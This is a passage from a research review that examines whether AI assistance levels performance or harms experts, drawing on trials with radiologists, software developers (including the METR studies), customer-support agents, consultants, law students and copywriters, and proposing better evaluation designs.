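The smaller figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know what will happen to its better radiologists as they are. Subtracting it from the average gain of 0.52 points implies a gain of about 0.18 for a radiologist one standard deviation above average, which is levelling. Subtracting the larger figure implies a loss of about 0.17, but this is not evidence of a crossover because it describes an accurate radiologist with only average calibration. Accurate radiologists tend to be well calibrated too (Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two traits). The 0.18-point estimate is uncertain, and Martin did not register the analysis in advance.

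The AI's accuracy mattered more clearly. Yu and colleagues grouped the judgements by how far the AI's probability was from the specialists' answer.

| Error in the AI's probability | Effect on radiologists' error (positive = better) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 |
| 20–40 | −1.5 |
| 40–60 | −3.6 |
| 60–80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

Very bad predictions were rare, with 371 judgements in the bottom row and over 176,000 in the top one. AI probabilities that were too low generally did less harm than those that were too high by the same amount, and those that were moderately too low were associated with an improvement.

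The pattern reversed for two of the 15 findings, pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For these, the radiologists gained more when the AI was less accurate. Yu and colleagues also warn that the X-rays the AI gets wrong may differ from the rest in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the harm done by bad advice.

### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement

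Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe the experiment that produced these data. Their analysis, Martin's and the one by Yu and colleagues all use data from that experiment, so they do not replicate each other.

Agarwal and colleagues focused on two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings, but giving radiologists its predictions had no significant average effect on their accuracy. The predictions did influence them, narrowing the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%.

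The average combined gains on some cases with losses on others. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped them when they had been unsure themselves and harmed them when they had been confident that a finding was absent. An expert who is rightly confident more often than a novice would be exposed to this harm more often, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test for that.

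To explain the pattern, they modelled how radiologists change their minds. The model uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets separate pieces of evidence be added together. The version that best fitted the data was

log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × the radiologist's own log-odds

An ideal decision-maker would give both a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI supplies new evidence that favours it by 10 to 1. The ideal answer is 71%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist would say 35%.

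Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but in the model it can't make an otherwise rational radiologist worse off. The harm comes from a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. Suppose that 10% of patients have a finding and the AI gives this patient a 25% chance. Taken alone, that is a reason for more suspicion. But if the radiologist has already noticed the faint shadow that the AI picked up, and put the chance at 40%, the AI's lower estimate may be a reason for less suspicion. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will then wrongly become more suspicious.

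Agarwal and colleagues sorted judgements by what this mistake should do to them.

| Predicted result of ignoring the overlap | Share of judgements | Observed change in error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way without going too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Moves the right way but may go too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Negative numbers are improvements. Weighted by their shares, the three rows average to an increase in error of about 0.2 points, which is why these large effects don't show in the overall result. Kong and colleagues had found little overlap between crowd workers and the AIs that advised them, so double counting could do little harm there. The risk is greater when a person and an AI examine the same image.

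In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI. If the AI had no effect on anyone, chance alone would make about half of them look better and half look worse, so this figure does not show that the AI harmed the other 52%.

The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the size of these effects may not carry over to more accurate current systems.

### Newer studies that compare doctors by seniority

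Recent studies often report results by job grade instead of measured skill. Most show either a narrower performance gap between grades or similar gains for everyone. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, gives intervals for each grade.

| Grade | Sensitivity alone | With AI | Effect, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | +4.7 (+1.9 to +7.1) |
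| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | +8.7 (+4.5 to +13.0) |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | +2.0 (−1.9 to +6.4) |

The consultants may or may not have gained, but their interval makes an average loss of more than about 2 points unlikely. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, did not fall. Job grade is a poor substitute for a test of skill, since the senior residents in the table found slightly fewer cancers without AI than the junior residents did.

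Studies of advice from language models have mostly had similar results. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-grade doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior doctors. Mid-grade doctors gained slightly more in percentage points, but their errors fell by only 46%, compared with 60% for senior doctors. The results show no sign of harm to senior doctors, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same cases twice.

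*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested AI advice on treating strokes. Correct decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists also improved, but not significantly, which the researchers attribute to a ceiling effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), differences between doctors at four levels of seniority were no longer significant once they had seen a model's suggestions. The study had only seven doctors at each level and five cases, so this is weak evidence that the differences disappeared.

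Not every study found a benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to +8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors included both residents and fully trained attending physicians, so the effect could have differed between the two groups even though the average difference was small.

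The same review reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gave radiologists a mixture of right and wrong suggestions about mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better, but were still often misled. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestions, so they don't measure the effect of assistance.

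Reviews that pool many imaging studies don't yet show whether AI assistance affects novices and experts differently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), on finding lung nodules in CT scans, found only one study that reported senior readers' sensitivity separately. Their sensitivity rose by 11 points with AI. The pooled gain for junior readers was 17.4 points, but the studies defined "junior" so differently that the review warns against comparing the two gains. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, but many of its subgroups contained a single reader.

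### Design choices worth copying

Evaluators should copy the basic design of the mammography trial, in which every reader judged every case in both conditions, in random order. The gap between readings has to be long enough for readers to forget the cases. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks in one version of their experiment and checked that this was long enough. Radiologists moved towards an AI prediction they could currently see, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. Detecting whether doctors such as endoscopists lose unaided skill through long use of AI requires a longer study.

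Analysts should measure readers' skill on different cases from those used to measure the effect of assistance, as Yu and colleagues did. The mammography trial could have done this without recruiting anyone else, because its 180 mammograms came in three sets of 60. An analyst could rank the readers on two sets, measure the effect of prompts on the third, and repeat this until each set has been the third. The analyst should fix the cutoff between novices and experts before anyone looks at the results.

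The trial also needs enough experts and enough difficult cases. With six readers and 15 cancers, the interval was 22 points wide. Narrowing it to 6 points would take roughly 14 times as many decisions.

Evaluators should test cases on which the AI fails as a separate set, because a routine sample may contain too few of them to reveal any harm. Alberdi and colleagues built such a set and kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the original sets, so that readers would not notice how often the software was failing. The results from such a set show what happens when the AI is wrong. To estimate the effect in ordinary use, the evaluator must weight them by how often the AI is wrong in practice.

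The choice of reference answer matters especially for experts. In the chest X-ray experiment, the five specialists' shared opinion defined the right answer, so a radiologist who saw something the panel missed would have counted as wrong. If that radiologist then abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's output, the trial would have recorded an improvement. The mammography trial avoided this problem by using biopsies and later screening results to define the right answer.

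## What trials with programmers found

The best-known evidence that AI assistance harms experts comes from a programming trial in early 2025. The trial had no novices, so it can't show by itself that AI helps novices while harming experts. A follow-up suggests that experienced programmers have since begun to save time with AI. The harm most likely to last is that senior programmers have to review the extra code AI lets other people submit.

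### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers of open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

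The developers completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also forecast time savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

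The developers could keep track of time. METR's main measure was the time they reported for each task, and they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Users therefore can't reliably tell an evaluator whether an assistant slows them down.

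### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 74 usable screen recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up the output (9%). On a task that took 119 minutes, the waiting, reviewing and cleaning up would take about 15 minutes. Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

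The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. This is what one would expect if prompting the assistant and checking and repairing its code took an expert more time than it saved.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI.
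- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew better. This is the closest the trial came to measuring an effect by skill, and its direction fits a crossover. But familiarity is only an indirect sign of skill, everyone in the comparison was an expert, and the researchers warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of the data. They also note that the result does not rule out large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. It is not known whether novices would have gained on the same tasks.

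Lack of practice with the tool is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down by a similar amount. The extra time also didn't clearly lead to better work, since code quality looked similar in both conditions.

However, developers produced 47% more lines of code with AI allowed, for each hour they had forecast the task to take. Measuring productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain in the same trial. This matters when comparing METR's results with those from companies, which mostly count code.

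### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the table, a minus sign means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed (interval) |
|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
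| From August 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| From August 2025: 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, but both of the newer intervals include zero, ranging from a sizeable saving to a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a trial that would make them do half of their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most.

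An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI cuts the time by 40% on half of a developer's tasks and adds 10% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 15%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 7%. If the developer keeps all of them out, the measured result is a 10% slowdown.

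The second trial had several other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long the first task had taken them. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much more.

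This kind of selection could also create a false crossover. If experts in a trial are more likely than novices to withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial will understate the experts' gain, perhaps by enough to make it look like a loss. Evaluators should record refusals and withheld tasks separately for novices and experts.

An outside analysis supports METR's explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI helps, so holding back the tasks they consider promising would lower the measured saving.

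TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range, the overall saving rose to about 20%.

These figures are rough because TFD gave no intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, leaning towards larger differences. The analysis also doesn't compare developers by skill. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, so the second trial, like the first, provides little evidence about novices.

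### Junior and senior developers at Microsoft

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023 the companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. The main measure was the number of completed pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval. Across the three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

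Only the Microsoft data allowed a comparison by seniority. Cui and colleagues estimated both the effect of using Copilot and the effect of being offered it, whether or not the developer used it.

| Group at Microsoft | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Junior level | +40% | +13% |
| Senior level | +7% | −8% |
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +15% |
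| Longer time at the company | +13% | −5% |
| Less productive before the trial | +33% | +11% |
| More productive before the trial | +24% | −3% |

The estimated effects of using Copilot look like levelling, although none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The estimated effects of being offered Copilot look like a crossover, and those differences were significant. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that Copilot harmed senior developers.

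That conclusion would go too far, because the significance tests apply to the gap between juniors and seniors, not to whether the effect on seniors was below zero. Cui and colleagues also warn that the gap could reflect differences in how many juniors and seniors used Copilot and how much they used it. Low use can explain an effect close to zero, but not the negative estimates for seniors.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the negative estimate for seniors, because few developers used Copilot in the period these estimates cover. Only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Over the whole period, the offer raised output by about 4% on average, which corresponded to an increase of about 22% among users. If the same ratio held for seniors, an 8% drop from the offer would mean that Copilot cut the output of the seniors who used it by about 45%. Such a large loss is hard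 to believe from a tool that suggests code, and it conflicts with the +7% estimated from a longer period.

Offering Copilot may also have affected senior developers who never used it. Microsoft assigned about two-thirds of the developers by team, so a senior with access often had junior colleagues with access too. If the juniors submitted more code, the senior might have spent more time reviewing it and less time writing. Cui and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

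Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of performance. At Accenture, where pull requests change a client's live software, developers submitted about one every eight weeks, compared with almost one a week at Microsoft. Quality didn't seem to suffer at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of successful attempts to compile code fell by 17%.

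### Do experts get more out of coding agents?

Coding agents can plan a change, edit many files and run tests with little supervision. Several studies suggest that experienced people use them more effectively, so experts may gain more from them than novices do, the reverse of the pattern this report covers.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that used Cursor. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the amount of code they merged each week rose by 39% after Cursor's agent became the default, compared with organisations that didn't have it. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. LeadDev reports that more experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for an explanation or a plan. Accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean that experts gain more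 from the agent. They might accept more because they write better instructions, or because they check less.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Another automated check looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests.

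The verified success rate was 15% among novices and 28% to 33% among users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% among novices and 15% among experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences between sessions.

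These results still don't show who gained more from Claude, because nobody did the same work without it. Experts would normally score higher than novices even if the assistant had no effect, and in a crossover they can do worse with the assistant than without it and still outscore novices. The ratings may also partly reflect how a session went, since one of the signals was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

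In the sessions, experts' success rate did not fall below that of intermediate users, which makes it less likely that experts' knowledge got in the way of working with an agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers valued agents for speeding up their work but still cared a great deal about code quality. However, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) notes a lack of studies of how developers with different levels of experience work with agents in real projects.

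### More code for senior developers to review

Assistance can also harm people who don't use it. In most software projects, another developer has to approve a change before it becomes part of the product, and the people who know the code best tend to do this reviewing. If AI helps everyone else submit more changes, these reviewers have less time for their own work.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this effect in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub's June 2021 preview of Copilot officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared the change in activity among contributors using those languages with the change among contributors using others, such as Java and C++. They classed the quarter of contributors with the most commits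 (saved changes to the code) before the preview as "core" and the rest as "peripheral".

After the preview, core contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. For a given number of pull requests, projects in the supported languages needed 2.4% more follow-up changes before the code was good enough to accept.

This looks like a crossover in output, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, and access to the preview was restricted. They estimated that each core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. It is hard to see how one extra review could displace 16 commits unless reviews also became much longer.

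Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, because the researchers ranked people by their commits before the preview and then measured how their number of commits changed. Comparing core contributors in supported languages with core contributors in unsupported languages would cancel this out. But the published equations assume that core and peripheral contributors would otherwise have followed the same monthly trend, so the estimated effect of Copilot may include some of the regression.

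*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides stronger and more recent evidence of a bottleneck in reviewing. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using records of about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

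The number of completed features, fixes and other pieces of work did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Output could also have risen if the average piece of work had become larger, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this. These results show that the overall reviewing load grew, but not how much of it fell on senior developers.

Suppose four junior developers each submit 10 pull requests a week and a senior developer spends half an hour reviewing each one, or 20 hours a week. If the juniors submit 23% more and each review takes 20% longer, the senior will spend about 29.5 hours a week on reviews. The senior loses more than a day of other work each week and couldn't recover that time by switching off their own assistant.

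A trial that randomly assigns individual developers could miss this loss completely. Seniors with and without the assistant would review code from the same juniors, so the extra load would fall on both groups and cancel out in the comparison. To detect it, an evaluator has to assign whole teams and record the time people spend on reviews.

### What holds for the tools of late 2026

METR measured its 19% slowdown with the models and editors of early 2025, so it is not a sound estimate for current agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% once they had autonomous ones. Software releases rose by only about 30%, which again suggests that writing code is no longer the main limit on output.

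There are also signs of large gains among highly skilled people. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In every economic model Kwa tried, this implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the gain was much smaller, an average slowdown among these researchers would be unlikely.

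Users' own reports are consistent with this but deserve less weight, because METR's first group of developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed so badly. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data.

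Current tools are therefore unlikely to slow experienced developers in general. They could still help novices and slow experts on particular kinds of task, especially where an expert can make a small change quickly and an agent's work takes a long time to check. Testing this would require giving novices and experts the same tasks with and without a current agent, which none of these studies did.

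Such a trial would have to avoid the selection bias that spoiled METR's second trial. METR suggests shorter sessions, higher pay and tasks that researchers choose in advance. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back those they don't want to do without AI, and would let an evaluator compare novices and experts on identical work. But they would also take experts away from the code they know best, where METR found the greatest slowdown. An evaluator could reduce this problem by choosing tasks from a project the experts maintain and giving the same tasks to newcomers to the project.

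## What trials in writing and office work found

Studies of writing and office work usually include both weaker and stronger performers on the same tasks, which METR's programming trials did not. Most found that AI narrowed the gap between the two groups, but a few found possible signs that it helped weaker performers and harmed stronger ones: slightly lower quality among experienced customer-support agents, lower exam scores among top law students, and worse advertisements from skilled writers who used an AI as a ghostwriter. None of these results is conclusive, and all involved models that are now several generations old.

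### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times in *Generative AI at Work*. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was roughly 30–34% among novice or lower-skilled agents, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*.

Less experienced and lower-skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and highest-skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This is levelling in speed and a possible crossover in quality. A support centre that tracked only issues per hour would have missed the decline in quality.

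Regression to the mean is less of a worry here than in many studies, because luck in earlier scores doesn't affect how long someone has worked in the job. The gradual rollout also let researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. But a gradual rollout is not random assignment, so the teams that went first may have differed in other ways.

Experienced agents may have lost quality because they worked faster, rather than because the suggestions misled them. A trial that held the number of conversations per hour constant could separate these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues finished their first draft in April 2023, so the size of the effects they found is weak evidence about current assistants.

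### Consultants on two kinds of task

The same assistant can help skilled professionals with one task and harm them on another that looks equally hard. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, through 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed this second assignment so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

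All the consultants first did a similar task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

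On the brand case, GPT-4 made the recommendations more persuasive but less often correct. A reviewer who judged only the quality of the argument would have recorded an improvement. Training seems to have made accuracy worse, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was borderline significant.

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than they had on an earlier unaided task, by about 43% for those in the bottom half on the earlier task and about 17% for those in the top half. Regression to the mean probably accounts for much of the difference between these gains, because the earlier scores were used both to group the consultants and to measure their improvement. Among all consultants, with and without AI, one extra point on the unaided task predicted only 0.17 extra points on the shoe tasks. Even if earlier scores predicted nothing among those with AI, the figure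 for those without it would be only about 0.5, so at least half of the gap between the top and bottom halves would have closed without AI.

A rough calculation that ignores the earlier scores still suggests that the more skilled half of the consultants gained from GPT-4. If scores followed a bell curve, the top-scoring half of the consultants without AI averaged about 4.7 on the shoe tasks, and the bottom-scoring half of those with GPT-4 alone averaged about 5.2. So even if GPT-4 had completely reversed the ranking, the more skilled half would still have scored higher with it. The calculation can't rule out a loss among a smaller group, such as the best tenth.

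The brand case is different because GPT-4's answer was usually wrong, so it could mislead consultants but rarely help them. Suppose every consultant had a 20% chance of giving up a right answer. Someone who would be right 95% of the time alone would lose 19 percentage points, and someone who would be right 60% of the time would lose 12. Experts would lose more, but novices would lose too, so this would not be a crossover. The comparison by skill did not cover this case, so it is unknown whether the best consultants were better at resisting the wrong answer.

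A newer model might well solve the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the set of tasks that AI does well to keep changing, so an evaluator has to find out where the current model fails instead of reusing a case that GPT-4 got wrong.

### Levelling among a wider range of people

Consultants at one firm are all highly educated, which limits what a study of them can show about novices. Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina for their 2026 experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The 520 people in the less educated group had at most a high-school diploma and less than half of a further qualification, while the other 654 had completed more than half of one. Everyone answered an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

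The overall score rose by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.83 in the more educated group, which shrank the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14. Scores with the assistant still varied widely, so the gap did not shrink simply because everyone reached the maximum. Regression to the mean is not a concern either, because the researchers did not group people by test score and compared those with and without AI within each group.

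Cruces and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to how people used the assistant, since the more educated participants tended to write more structured prompts. An average across the more educated participants could still hide a loss among the best of them.

In an earlier experiment by Noy and Zhang, college-educated professionals each completed two short writing tasks, and half of them could use ChatGPT for the second. According to *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), people who had done poorly on the first task improved in both quality and speed with ChatGPT. Those who had done well became faster but did not improve in quality, so the result was levelling on both measures. The half without ChatGPT provides a check on regression to the mean, as long as the analysis compares people with similar scores on the first task.

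### Did top law students lose ground?

The exam study by Choi and Schwarcz is the best-known evidence of a loss among top performers in writing and analysis. It compared students' scores on an unaided exam with their scores on a later exam taken with GPT-4. Duncan reports that top students' scores dropped by 20%, but Practice Source reports a drop of about 20 percentage points and an average gain of 29 points. The gains came on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 did not improve the essays.

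Luck could more easily explain the 20-point loss if it came from the essays than if it came from the multiple-choice questions. Luck on the first exam can make top students fall back towards the class average, but not below it. If the class gained an average of 29 points on the multiple-choice questions, top students could lose 20 through luck alone only if they had started at least 49 points above the unaided average, which is hard to believe. On the essays, where there was no average gain, they would only need to have started 20 points above the unaided average.

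Top students may also have tried less hard if the second exam did not count towards their grades. Choi and Schwarcz acknowledged several limitations in how they measured the effect by skill. In their later paper with Monahan, they summarised the result for top students as no effect or a slightly negative one, a much weaker claim than a 20-point drop.

Choi and Schwarcz also report that GPT-4 alone, given the best prompts, outperformed the average student who had access to it. This suggests that students could have got more from GPT-4. A top student might therefore have lost marks both by accepting weak answers and by rejecting good ones.

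Choi and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 59 law students, who each completed four tasks that a junior lawyer might do. One group used GPT-4 to draft a legal complaint and a contract, and the other used it to write a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

To measure how the effect varied with skill, the researchers calculated how strongly a student's grade on one unaided task predicted their grade on another task. A slope of 0.66 means that students who scored one grade point higher on the first task tended to score 0.66 points higher on the second. A flatter slope with GPT-4 suggests that it narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students.

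| Task | Average effect on grade | Slope without GPT-4 | Slope with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Contract | +0.24 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Handbook | +0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Client memo | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Comparing the slopes with and without GPT-4 is a good way to deal with regression to the mean, because the slope without it shows how much of a student's lead would have vanished anyway. On the complaint and the contract, roughly a third to nearly half of the lead vanished without GPT-4, and much more vanished with it. Choi and colleagues concluded that the weakest students gained most and that top students gained little or nothing.

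Combined with the average grades, the slopes could imply that students who scored above about 3.3 (a B+) on another task would write a worse complaint with GPT-4 than without it. For the contract, that threshold is about 3.8.

However, the slopes with and without GPT-4 come from different pairs of tasks. Students who drafted the complaint unaided also drafted the contract unaided, so the slope of 0.66 links two similar tasks. Those who drafted the complaint with GPT-4 had done the handbook and the memo unaided, so the slope of 0.16 links the complaint to two rather different tasks. That slope might have been low even without GPT-4. Choi and colleagues had to assume that each task predicts the others equally well, and the slopes of 0.01 and 0.29 between the handbook and the memo make that assumption doubtful. The trial therefore gives only moderate support for levelling and very little for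 a crossover.

GPT-4 had a clearer effect on time. It cut the average time students spent by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, and slow and fast students saved roughly the same number of minutes. A top student who wrote an equally good contract in two-thirds of the time still benefited.

A later trial avoided the problem with the task pairs by randomising who used which tool on which task. In it, 127 students each did two tasks unaided, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on legal sources (Michigan Law, 2025). Unlike the older models, both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, according to *AI-Powered Lawyering*. In another trial, with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. These averages don't establish that the best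 students gained, but they make the GPT-4 results a poor guide to what lawyers should expect now.

### Drafts and comments

In *Large language model in creative work*, Chen and Chan (2024) ran an experiment on advertising copy that compared an assistant that writes a first draft for the user to edit (a "ghostwriter") with one that comments on the user's own draft (a "sounding board"). They ran the finished advertisements on social media and counted clicks, so the results did not depend on a grader's judgment.

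| | Model as ghostwriter | Model as sounding board |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexperts | No significant benefit | Better advertisements |
| Experts | Worse advertisements | No clear benefit or harm reported |

The ghostwriter harmed experts and did not significantly help nonexperts, while the sounding board helped nonexperts with no reported loss among experts. A summary that combined the gain from the sounding board with the loss from the ghostwriter would describe a crossover that the experiment did not find with either kind of help.

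Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the experts' loss if Chen and Chan classified people before assigning them to a condition, because luck would then affect every condition equally. But clicks are an imperfect measure, because an advertisement can attract clicks without selling anything.

Chen and Chan analyzed the texts and concluded that ghostwriting caused *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. An expert who edits an AI's draft has to notice what it lacks, including ideas they would have started with if they had written it themselves. When the AI comments on the expert's draft instead, the expert's own ideas are already on the page, and a bad comment is easy to ignore.

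A simple model shows how the form of help can change the pattern. Suppose that revision closes half of the distance between the text a writer starts with and the best text that writer could produce:

final quality = starting quality + ½ × (best possible quality − starting quality)

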